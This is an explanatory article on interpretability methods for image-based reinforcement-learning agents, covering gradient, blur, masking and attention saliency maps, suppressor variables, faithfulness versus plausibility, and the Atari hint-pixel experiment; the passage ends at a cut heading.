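# Why saliency maps of image-based agents can highlight regions that look unimportant to people

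## What a saliency map of an image-based agent shows

A saliency map is a heat map over an image, in which brighter regions have higher computed importance to a neural network's output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which label what a picture contains, and later for image-based agents, which repeatedly receive images and choose actions based on them. Examples of such agents include programs that play video games from the screen, driving systems, robots with cameras, and models that operate a computer desktop. Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature (a pixel, a patch, or an object) contributes to a particular output.

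People make saliency maps to find out what a decision was based on. With agents, the maps are often puzzling because the bright regions may cover scenery, a score counter or empty road. The viewer cannot tell from the map alone whether the agent depends on something odd or the map is wrong, since both happen. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what an agent computes and what each kind of map measures.

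### An agent that plays from pixels

Much of the early work used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. A single frame of the racing game Enduro shows the player's car on a road that runs to the horizon, where new cars appear. It also shows distant mountains and a score.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven games, including Enduro, from the screen alone. Their program turned each frame of 210 × 160 pixels grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 × 84 and stacked it with the three frames before it. The network therefore received 28,224 numbers and returned one number for each of the nine actions available in Enduro.

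Those output numbers are Q-values. The agent collects a reward rₜ at each step t, here the change in the game score, and the quantity it learns to maximise is the total from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for turning what it receives into probabilities of actions. The Q-value of an action is the expected total after taking that action in situation s and following the policy from then on. The state value is the expected total from the situation as a whole, averaged over the actions that the policy might pick:

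Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]  and  V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)·Q(s, a).

The simplest agents take the action with the highest Q-value. Another common design, the actor-critic agent, has an actor that outputs the policy's action probabilities and a critic that outputs the state value.

Suppose the road ahead is empty in the Enduro frame. The state value is high, and all nine Q-values are nearly equal because steering a little left or right makes little difference. If a car is directly in front, the Q-values differ more. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes a network built around this observation. One stream computes the state value, and another computes the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the state's overall value. The maps that follow come from this kind of agent,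 which plays Enduro well. One scored about 2,258, compared with about 861 for the human player in the paper.

### Ways of making the map

**Gradient maps.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier so simple that its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. In that case the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is no weighted sum, but very close to a given image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

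w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The map shows |w| at every pixel (for a colour image, the largest value among the colour channels), and one backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The brighter a pixel is, the more a small change to it moves the score.

A saliency map of an agent replaces S with one of the agent's outputs. Wang and colleagues computed two maps for Enduro, using |∇ₛV(s)| for the value stream and |∇ₛA(s, a)| for the advantage stream, where a is the action with the largest advantage. The value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon, and also the score. The advantage map stayed nearly dark on an open road and lit up when a car was immediately in front. Researchers still use gradients of Q-values. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest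 gradients and uses the masked image to train an agent's visual encoder.

A gradient measures how sensitive an output is to tiny changes in the input, which can differ from importance in the ordinary sense. For example, an output might equal min(1, 3c), where c is the darkness of a car's pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. At c = 0.8, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, because making the car slightly darker or lighter doesn't change the output. The gradient map would not highlight the car, even though deleting it would reduce the output to 0. Gradient maps also tend to be scattered, partly because the derivative covers pixel changes that would never occur in a real game frame.

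**Blur maps.** These belong to the perturbation maps, which come from altering part of the input and measuring what happens to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, chose a blur because a plain grey square, the older choice, adds edges and a colour of its own. For a point (i, j) in the current frame Iₜ they mix the frame with a blurred copy of it:

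Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M) + blur(Iₜ) ⊙ M.

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The network then runs on the altered frame. Its raw action scores before conversion into probabilities, the logits πᵤ, give the map for the policy, and the state value gives a second map:

S_policy = ½ ‖πᵤ(original) − πᵤ(blurred)‖²  and  S_value = ½ (V(original) − V(blurred))².

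Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes about 256 runs of the network. A region is bright on the map if removing detail there changes the network's output.

Squaring the changes in the logits removes their sign, so a bright region may have counted for or against the chosen action. Blurring leaves an area of uniform colour unchanged, so that area stays dark however much its colour affects the network. The logits can also change without affecting the policy, because action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a blur adds the same amount c to all n logits, the agent behaves exactly as before, yet S_policy equals ½nc², which is 4.5 for nine actions and c = 1.

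**Object masking.** Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, thought pixel maps too vague to read and worked with whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored templates, paints the object over with the background colour to obtain a new situation sₒ, and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value:

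w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a).

This method keeps the sign of the change in Q. If Q for steering left is 12.0 with a rival car on the road and 12.6 without it, then w = −0.6, which means the car lowers the estimated value of steering left. However, the method depends on templates, so it cannot highlight an object that has no template.

Relevance propagation starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, until the shares reach the pixels. The resulting map shows how much of that output is attributed to each pixel. For Atari agents, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) divided the shares in most layers in proportion to the size of each contribution, counting positive and negative contributions separately. Near the pixels, it used cruder rules, such as equal shares. The map's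 appearance therefore depends partly on the choice of rule.

Class activation maps stop earlier, at the last convolutional layer, where a stack of small grids L¹, L², … records visual features by position. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata adapted Grad-CAM to action scores. They average the gradient of the action's score over each grid to get that grid's weight αₖ, add up the weighted grids Σₖ αₖLᵏ, damp the negative values and stretch the result over the frame. Bright areas show only roughly where features that favour the action are active, because the grid is much coarser than the frame.

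**Attention maps.** Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which combines information from different image patches by means of weights. In the usual form each patch i has a query vector qᵢ and each patch j a key vector kⱼ, both of length d, and the weight that i gives to j is

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all patches.

An attention map shows these weights. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes an agent by Zambaldi and colleagues whose attention weights connect the objects in a scene, so a reader can inspect the relations the agent has learned. The weights measure how much of each patch enters a mixture inside the network, which may differ from how much the final action depends on that patch.

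### What changes when the network is an agent

A classifier's saliency map usually concerns one label for one picture. For an agent, the term "the saliency map" is ambiguous unless it is clear which output the map concerns.

Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions important to the actor and to the critic were in general very different. In one frame of Space Invaders, a shooting game, the critic's map was still bright over an alien that the agent had just destroyed. No player needs that spot to aim. Similarly, the score in Enduro doesn't help with steering, but it may well carry information about how the game is going, which is relevant to the expected future reward that the value stream computes. A viewer who mistakes a value map for a map of the decision will see many highlights that seem irrelevant, though neither the map nor the agent is necessarily at fault.

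Q-values have the same problem, because every Q-value includes the state value. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, a submarine game, the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions averaged about 0.04, while the state value averaged about 15. These figures don't establish what any particular map shows, because the size of a value is not the size of its gradient. But they illustrate how an object that raises or lowers all the Q-values together could dominate a map of Q(s, a) without affecting which action has the highest Q-value. A later formula, SARFA, is intended to remove this weakness.

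Atari games also offer between 3 and 18 actions, and the maps for different actions can differ, although they are sometimes similar. In BeamRider, a space shooter, Weitkamp and colleagues saw the map highlight the row of remaining torpedoes in the upper right corner of the screen, even in frames where the agent's action would not have fired one. The agent chose a torpedo-firing action in 219 of 300 frames with this highlight. The maps are consistent with two explanations: the torpedoes may matter to all the action scores, or the coarse map may be picking up a feature that is always active.

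Mnih and colleagues stacked four frames because one screen is not enough to know the situation. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a still frame does not show velocity. A gradient map of such an agent has four layers, one for each frame. Merging these layers over the latest frame can produce a bright patch on bare road where a car was a moment ago.

Greydanus and colleagues instead used agents with a recurrent memory and blurred only the current frame. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's fixed behaviour and didn't need to follow the ball from frame to frame. However, the memory may already have held the ball's course, in which case blurring one frame would remove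 little information. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They called this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

People who call a saliency map good may mean different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of these for language models, and the terms also apply to images. A faithful map agrees with what the network's output depends on, while a plausible map agrees with what a person expects to be important. A map that highlights the car ahead in Enduro is immediately plausible, but looking at it can't establish whether it is faithful, because that depends on the network.

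Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. If people already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility. Scoring a map by its likeness to regions that people have marked also measures plausibility, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists it among the usual ways of doing so. The rule is a problem for much of the work on agents because, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the typical study makes maps for a few moments of a single agent's play and then interprets them by eye.

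Usefulness is a third property, and a map can have it without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misrepresented the model. A map can also be faithful without helping anyone. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict the next move of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw ordinary screenshots, a difference that chance could easily explain. The result is little evidence either way about whether the maps were faithful.

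Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness because they have no independent record of what the network's output depended on, so they use proxies. For example, they delete pixels, starting with the brightest on the map, and check how quickly the output gets worse. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies this test to a model that handles images and text. The proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

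Heat maps are also limited because they give each region its own score, which makes sense if the regions contribute independently. Suppose two cars block the road in Enduro and either one is enough to make the agent brake. Masking one car doesn't change the agent's action, because it still brakes for the other. Both cars therefore score zero, and the map is dark over the only two things that matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, for a given model, task and range of inputs, and they expect that no method will be strictly faithful everywhere.

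### The four combinations

For the bright region that looks unimportant, we can ask whether the network's output depends on it and whether it is task-relevant, meaning that a competent person would need it to choose the action. The answers are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The region is task-relevant | The region is not task-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **The network uses the region** | The agent steers by the car ahead. A faithful map is bright there, and looks right. | The agent steers by the mountains. A faithful map is bright there, and looks wrong. |
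| **The network does not use the region** | The agent ignores the car ahead. A faithful map is dark there; an unfaithful one may be bright, and looks right. | The agent ignores the mountains. A faithful map is dark there; an unfaithful one may be bright, and looks wrong. |

A bright patch on the mountains could belong in either box of the right-hand column. If the network uses the mountains, the map is accurate and the agent needs attention. Its developers might vary the scenery in training, or keep the agent off roads with a different skyline. If the network does not use the mountains, the agent may be sound, and it is the map that needs to be repaired or discarded. Someone who confuses the two cases may retrain a good agent because of a misleading map, or dismiss as noise the only visible warning that the agent depends on the mountains.

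The left-hand column includes a danger that is easier to miss. If a map highlights the car ahead but the network doesn't use the car, people have no reason to look further, whereas odd highlights at least lead them to ask why. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend. They suggest this may be the worst case of all.

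Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent to play Enduro that never reached human scores, and its policy map highlighted the distant mountains but not a nearby rival car. They presumed that the agent was using the mountains as an anchor for navigation. The map is computed from changes in the logits, so it is some evidence that the network responds to that part of the frame. It is weaker evidence that the agent steers by the mountains, because the logits can shift without changing behaviour and because blurred skylines did not appear in training. A counterfactual test, which changes the scene in a controlled way and compares the outcome with a stated claim, would test this more directly. For example, it could move the mountains sideways, leave the road and the cars where they are, and check whether the agent's car turns.

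## Scattered highlights in gradient maps of Atari agents

Wang and colleagues displayed their Enduro maps as colour pictures, with the grey game frame in the green and blue channels and the gradient in the red channel, so pixels with a large gradient have a red tint. The tint covered the score, but most of the other tinted areas would look important to a driver.

Later researchers found gradient maps much harder to read. Greydanus and colleagues printed gradient maps of an actor-critic agent next to their own blur maps, and said they developed the blur because of the "generally poor quality" of gradient maps. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, left gradient maps out of their analysis because they may highlight regions with no task-relevant objects. Both complaints are about how the maps look, and they aren't independent,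 because the second paper cites Greydanus and colleagues for its claim.

The scatter isn't universal either. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) reports that an agent's gradient maps in a shooting game centred on the monster. In a second task, collecting medical kits, the brightest area was a corner of the screen that had kits in it and no wall. Here too, the maps were judged reasonable by looking at them.

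Several things can scatter the highlights of a gradient map, and most of them don't require anything to be wrong with the agent.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a pixel. A pixel's contribution is the part of the output that comes from the pixel having its current value rather than another. These are different quantities, and either can be large while the other is zero.

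In Enduro, a gradient map can highlight the road near the horizon even when it is empty. For example, if the state value is V = 10 − 4c, where c is 0 when a patch of distant road is empty and 1 when a car fills it, the derivative with respect to c is −4 even when the patch is empty, so the patch is bright. But the empty patch contributes nothing to the value relative to an empty-road baseline, and blurring it would leave the value unchanged. Wang and colleagues explain the bright horizon similarly, as the place where a new car could affect future performance. The map is accurate, but a viewer who thinks it shows what the agent responded to will suspect an error.

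Saturation has the opposite effect, as with the dark car in min(1, 3c). In a simpler case, f(x) = min(1, x) has a derivative of zero at x = 2, although x accounts for the whole output of 1. Such flat stretches are common in neural networks. Most of the networks discussed here use rectifiers, units that compute max(0, a), and one rectifier is enough to build this function, since min(1, x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

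A saturated object also leaves the map to whatever else has a gradient. Suppose the output is

f(x, y) = min(1, x) + 0.01·y, with x = 2 and y = 1,

where x stands for the car ahead and y for a patch of sky. The output is 1.01, and the sky supplies about 1% of it. The derivative is 0 for the car and 0.01 for the sky, so the sky is the only thing on the map.

### The scale of the colours

How bright that sky looks depends on how the program converts gradients into colours in the last step. If it divides each map by the map's largest value, a sky gradient of 0.01 becomes 1 when it is the largest, and the sky gets the strongest colour. Frames whose largest gradients are 10 and 0.001 then look equally intense.

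In the Enduro result, the advantage map is dark on an open road and bright behind another car. This contrast can only appear if both frames share a color scale. If each frame had its own scale, the brightest pixel on the open road would be as red as the brightest pixel just before a collision, and scattered highlights on pixels that barely affect the output would fill the open-road frame.

Guo and colleagues normalise blur maps in a related way, dividing each map by the sum of its scores so that it adds up to 1. This is reasonable because they compare the maps with distributions of human gaze, which also add up to 1. But the division removes the overall size of the effect. A map with a score of 0.0001 at every point becomes identical to a map with a score of 100 at every point, although in the first case nothing on the screen made any noticeable difference to the agent.

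This is the easiest cause of misleading highlights to remove. Using the same scale for every frame, with numbers printed beside it, is enough.

### Changes that no game frame contains

Greydanus and colleagues attribute the poor look of gradient maps to the unrealistic pixel changes that a gradient covers. To see how large this effect can be, suppose an Atari agent with four stacked frames, and so 28,224 inputs, outputs a weighted sum of those inputs. Half the weights are +0.001 and half are −0.001, scattered at random. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other pixel by 0.01 adds only a faint speckle, but moves the output by about 0.28. Brightening the whole screen by 0.01 doesn't change the output, because the effects cancel. The effects also mostly cancel for a car that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, which typically moves the output by about 0.005.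 The gradient map of this network is equally bright everywhere. It correctly shows the effect of changing each pixel alone, but reveals almost nothing about the effect of a car, because pixels in a real game change together.

The blur method considers only changes in the direction of the blur. Greydanus and colleagues point out that the difference between the outputs for the original and blurred frames approximates a gradient in that single direction. Their score is proportional to the square of this difference. They hypothesize that the restriction to one direction makes their maps easier to interpret, which fits the arithmetic above. But easier to interpret means more plausible, and a locally blurred frame is itself an image that the game never shows.

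### Gradients that change from one input to the next

A function can follow a simple trend and still have a wild derivative. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), with derivative f′(x) = 1 + 10·cos(1000x).

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but this small ripple almost completely determines the gradient, which swings between −9 and 11. The gradient is about 6.6 at x = 1 and about −2.9 at x = 1.001.

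In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 rectifiers in each layer and random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

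They also proved a result for ordinary layered networks at the start of training. For a typical pair of inputs, the correlation between the two gradients is

1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers between the unit in question and the output.

"Typical" means that each input activates half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both. The correlation falls by half with each layer because the number of paths through the network grows much faster than the number of paths that both inputs share. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly slow this fall. Balduzzi and colleagues predict that with skip connections and suitable rescaling, the correlation would be 0.7 even at 100 layers.

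Shattering would give two almost identical frames very different gradient maps. In a video of the agent's play, the highlights would flicker even though the scene and the agent's behaviour barely changed.

Shattering may not explain much of the scatter on Atari maps, and it probably contributes less for these small agents than for deep image classifiers without skip connections. The network of Wang and colleagues has only three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer before the output of each stream. Four layers give a correlation of 1/16, whereas 24 layers give about 6 in 100 million. The theorem also covers untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. In addition, consecutive frames of a game are far more alike than a typical pair of inputs.

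### A pixel that cancels noise

The causes so far come from using the gradient to measure importance. Another comes from how a good network handles noise, and it also affects maps made by blurring or masking.

Suppose a network has to recover a quantity z, which is either 1 or −1, from two pixels:

x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d.

Here d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with z. In Enduro, x₁ might be a patch of road where a car may be, and x₂ a patch of sky. The light in the game changes between day and night, and d would be the part of the brightness that both patches share. The best the network can do is to subtract:

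output = x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z.

If z = 1 and d = 3, the pixels are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the output is 1, which is correct. The derivative is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so a gradient map shows the two pixels as equally bright. Masking x₂ by setting it to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4, a shift three times the size of the original output. Masking x₁ changes the output to −3, a shift of 4. The squared formula of the blur maps would give scores of 4.5 for x₂ and 8 for x₁. All of these methods highlight the sky pixel, x₂, although nobody could learn anything about z from it alone.

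Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by suppressing noise in another variable. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example to warn brain researchers, who often took a large weight on a measurement channel as a sign that the channel recorded the brain process under study. In their version, z is the signal of interest and d is something like the patient's heartbeat.

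They also constructed a case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The first channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second had a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination reached 0.92, but it had to give the second channel twice the weight of the first. They write that nonzero weights on two channels show only that the signal is present in at least one of them. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

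Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the argument to saliency maps in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They distinguish the filter, the set of weights that extracts the answer, from the pattern, the direction in which the data vary when the answer varies. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). A gradient map of a linear model shows the filter, which depends largely on the noise it has to remove. If the ratio of noise between the pixels changes, the filter's direction has to change too, even if the signal stays in the same place.

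Their analysis also gives a reason for the untidy look of many maps. A common improvement on the plain gradient multiplies it by the input, which in the example gives

(1, −1) ⊙ (4, 3) = (4, −3).

The signal accounts for (1, 0) of this and the disturbance for (3, −3). In the forward pass, 3 and −3 add up to zero, but on the map they remain as two bright spots in different places. With thousands of pixels, there can be many such spots. Kindermans and colleagues tested their idea on VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. They compared how much information different directions in a unit's input capture about its output. Directions learned from the data captured more than the weights did, and they concluded that deep networks work largely under conditions where noise shapes the weights. They didn't test agents. Atari agents have far fewer layers, and their games have less visual clutter than photographs,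 so noise could account for a different share of their weights.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out how several explanation methods behave in a noisier version of the example, where the second pixel allows only partial cancellation. In one of their settings (noise correlation 0.8, variances 0.8 and 0.5), the formulas give weights of about 0.70 for the informative pixel and −0.71 for the suppressor. A gradient map would therefore show the suppressor as very slightly brighter than the informative pixel. Integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP also assign importance to the suppressor.

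Pixel flipping, the deletion test that researchers use as a proxy for faithfulness, also assigns importance to the suppressor. In the same setting, removing the suppressor raises the squared error by about 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative pixel. A map that highlights the suppressor would therefore pass the test, so researchers cannot use this usual check to tell whether the highlight is misleading.

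A few of the methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and these few all use statistics of the training data as well as the network. The simplest computes the covariance between each pixel and the output, an approach that goes back to the neuroimaging paper. In the two-pixel example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

These derivations cover a linear model with two inputs, which is much simpler than an Atari agent. Wilming and colleagues describe the model as a minimal counterexample and leave nonlinear cases to later work. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses those cases, but also starts from the two-pixel example.

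### Whether the cancelling pixel is important

One reply is that the network does use x₂, since removing x₂ makes its answer wrong. On this view, a map that highlights x₂ is faithful, and the mistake is to assume that a bright pixel must carry information about z.

The critics Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) instead argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that, for the purposes people usually have in mind, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model is supposed to predict. They call this the statistical association property. They say it is needed for checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and choosing where to intervene.

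The statistical association property conflicts with another popular requirement, the sensitivity axiom. Under that axiom, if an input and a comparison input differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. The inputs (4, 3) and (4, 0) differ only in x₂ and produce outputs of 1 and 4, so x₂ must receive a nonzero score under the axiom but a score of zero under the statistical association property. No method can satisfy both, and more experiments won't resolve the conflict, because it is a disagreement about what "important" should mean.

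Haufe and colleagues do have a good argument that "use" is less clear than the reply assumes. If the light changes so that d goes from 3 to 5, both pixels change, to 6 and 5, and the output is still 1. In the game, the output doesn't depend on the light. It depends on x₂ only if somebody changes x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which produces a combination such as (4, 0) that can never occur when z is 1 or −1. In the noisier version, where the cancellation is incomplete, a change in the disturbance can change the output, but not in a way that follows z.

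When a saliency map highlights the sky, the agent may be steering by it, which would be alarming, or using it to correct for the light, which is sensible. Haufe and colleagues name lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification. The two uses produce the same map and the same result when the sky is masked. Changing the light over the whole scene would help to tell them apart, since an agent that corrects for the light should behave as before.

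The correcting agent's subtraction works only as long as the sky and the road share the same disturbance. If a new background makes the sky brighter by 2 and leaves the road unchanged, then x₂ = d + 2 and the output becomes z − 2, which is wrong for both values of z. A developer who plans to move the agent to different scenery therefore has reason to care about that bright patch, even though it carries no information about cars. The developer needs to know that the network depends on x₂, and the statistical association property would hide this.

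The covariance method has a corresponding weakness. Suppose there is a third pixel x₃ = z, perhaps a second marker for the same car, and the network gives it no weight. Its covariance with the output is 1, the same as that of x₁. The method therefore highlights x₃, which the network ignores, while still leaving out a pixel that the network uses. Haufe and colleagues describe the statistical association property as necessary for their purposes but not sufficient.

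The target is also less clear for an agent than for a classifier, which has correct labels. The nearest equivalent in an actor-critic agent is the future reward that the critic estimates, so the argument applies fairly directly to value maps. To apply it to the actor, one would first have to decide what a pixel should be associated with, such as the best available action.

### What smoothing and integrated gradients repair

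Researchers have proposed many improvements on the plain gradient. Smoothing, as in the method SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the average. Integrated gradients starts from a comparison image x′, the baseline, which is often completely black, and follows a straight line from there to the actual image x. The score of pixel j is

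(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt,

which is the average gradient along the line multiplied by the total change in the pixel. The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For the saturated function min(1, x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This is the correct contribution, whereas the plain gradient at x = 2 is zero.

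| Output | Input | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x), a saturated object | x = 2 | 0 | 0.16 (noise with standard deviation 1) | 1 |
| x + 0.01·sin(1000x), a ripple | x = 1 | 6.6 | 1.0 (noise with standard deviation 0.01) | 1.01 |
| 10 − 4c, an empty horizon | c = 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| x₁ − x₂, a cancelling pixel | (4, 3) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 4 and −3 |

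Smoothing reduces the ripple well but barely helps with saturation. The noise has to be large to reach the sloped part of min(1, x), and larger noise takes the image further from anything the game displays. Smoothing changes nothing for a weighted sum of pixels, because the gradient is the same for every image, so the speckled network with 28,224 inputs would keep its uniformly bright map.

Integrated gradients handles saturation, the ripple and the empty horizon because it measures contribution relative to the baseline, but this also makes its results depend on the baseline. If a pixel is black in both the frame and the baseline, the factor xⱼ − xⱼ′ is zero and so is the score, however much the network relies on that pixel being dark. This limits the method's use for Atari agents, since many of the games have black backgrounds. The line from a black image to the frame also passes through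 dimmed screens that the agent has probably never received.

The suppressor stays on the map with a score of −3. Wilming and colleagues conclude that this happens for any baseline that differs from the input. Their printed formula contains squared pixel values, which a linear model cannot produce, but the conclusion holds when the baseline differs from the input in x₂. A baseline of (3, 3), which has the same light as the frame but no signal, gives scores of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as the critics want. Choosing that baseline, however, requires knowing in advance which part of the image is disturbance. Kindermans and colleagues make the same point about a related method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, in which choosing the reference point amounts to estimating the noise.

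Other methods alter the backward pass. Guided Backpropagation, for example, treats the rectifiers differently and produces much crisper pictures. Kindermans and colleagues show that for a linear model it reduces to the plain gradient, so it also keeps the suppressor. The crispness may have little to do with the network's decision, because some attribution methods produce pictures that resemble a simple edge detector's output.

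### Attribution as a set of choices

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that such differences are inevitable because every attribution method makes assumptions. They sort the methods by five usually hidden choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, which path it follows from the reference to the input, which altered inputs it tries, and what quantity it passes back through the network. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two maps is correct, because the maps rest on different definitions of importance.

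Attribution methods disagree substantially in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report the assumptions behind it, and they offer a ten-item checklist. For an Atari agent, it would make sense to also report which output the map explains and whether all frames share a colour scale.

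This view goes too far if it suggests that all maps are equally good, because a map can still be wrong by the chosen definition of "important". If importance means contribution, for example, the plain gradient is wrong in the saturated case. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature in the world. Gradient methods reveal causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arise, and authors rarely state these assumptions.

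## Agents that do use an irrelevant region, and the hint-pixel experiment

Sometimes an odd highlight is accurate, because the agent does depend on a part of the screen that a person would ignore. Greydanus and colleagues built such agents on purpose to see whether their blur maps would reveal the fault.

### Hints at the top of the screen

The researchers recorded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in every frame. They then encoded that action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the frame, with one position for each action. The expert's choice was lit and the rest were dark. New agents learned to predict the expert's action from these frames instead of learning from the game score, and they could do this by reading only the hint pixels. Control agents received frames with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game.

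Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level on average. Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. The maps of the agents with true hints were bright over the hint pixels.

The control group makes this better evidence than a single odd map. Both groups had similar-looking pixels in the same place, so the difference between their maps must come from what the agents learned. If blurring a few bright dots disturbed every network regardless of training, both sets of maps would have highlighted them.

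It is less clear how much the agents relied on the hints. Greydanus and colleagues call the agents with true hints overfit, but in some frames these agents' maps also highlighted the ball. The researchers didn't report changing the hints after training. They could have shown the hint for "left" in frames where the expert would go right, and counted how often the agent went left.

### What 31 students made of the maps

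The researchers also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University about two agents that played Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent was overfit and the other was a control. The students watched videos of both, answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy.

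| Answer | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 people) | 58.1% (18 people) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15 people) | 25.8% (8 people) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5 people) | 16.1% (5 people) |

Students who changed their answer generally explained that the overfit agent attended to "the green dots". On another question, 21 of the 31 students said after seeing the maps that this agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Only 18 named the control agent as more robust, so at least three noticed the cue but didn't draw the expected conclusion.

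The sample is small, with a net shift of seven people. The published totals don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction, which affects how likely it is that chance would produce such a shift. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, chance would produce a shift that lopsided about 1.6% of the time. If nine switched to it and two switched away, it would do so about 6.5% of the time.

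Everyone also saw the plain videos first. Some students may have changed their answers because they were watching for a second time, or because they guessed from the coloured patches over a row of dots what the researchers wanted them to notice. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have helped separate these effects.

The planted fault was also easy to spot, because the dots stayed in a fixed place, away from the play, and were visible in every frame. The survey didn't include a sound agent whose map wrongly highlighted the dots, so nobody knows whether the students would have recognised that the map was inaccurate or rejected that agent too.

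### Readings without a test

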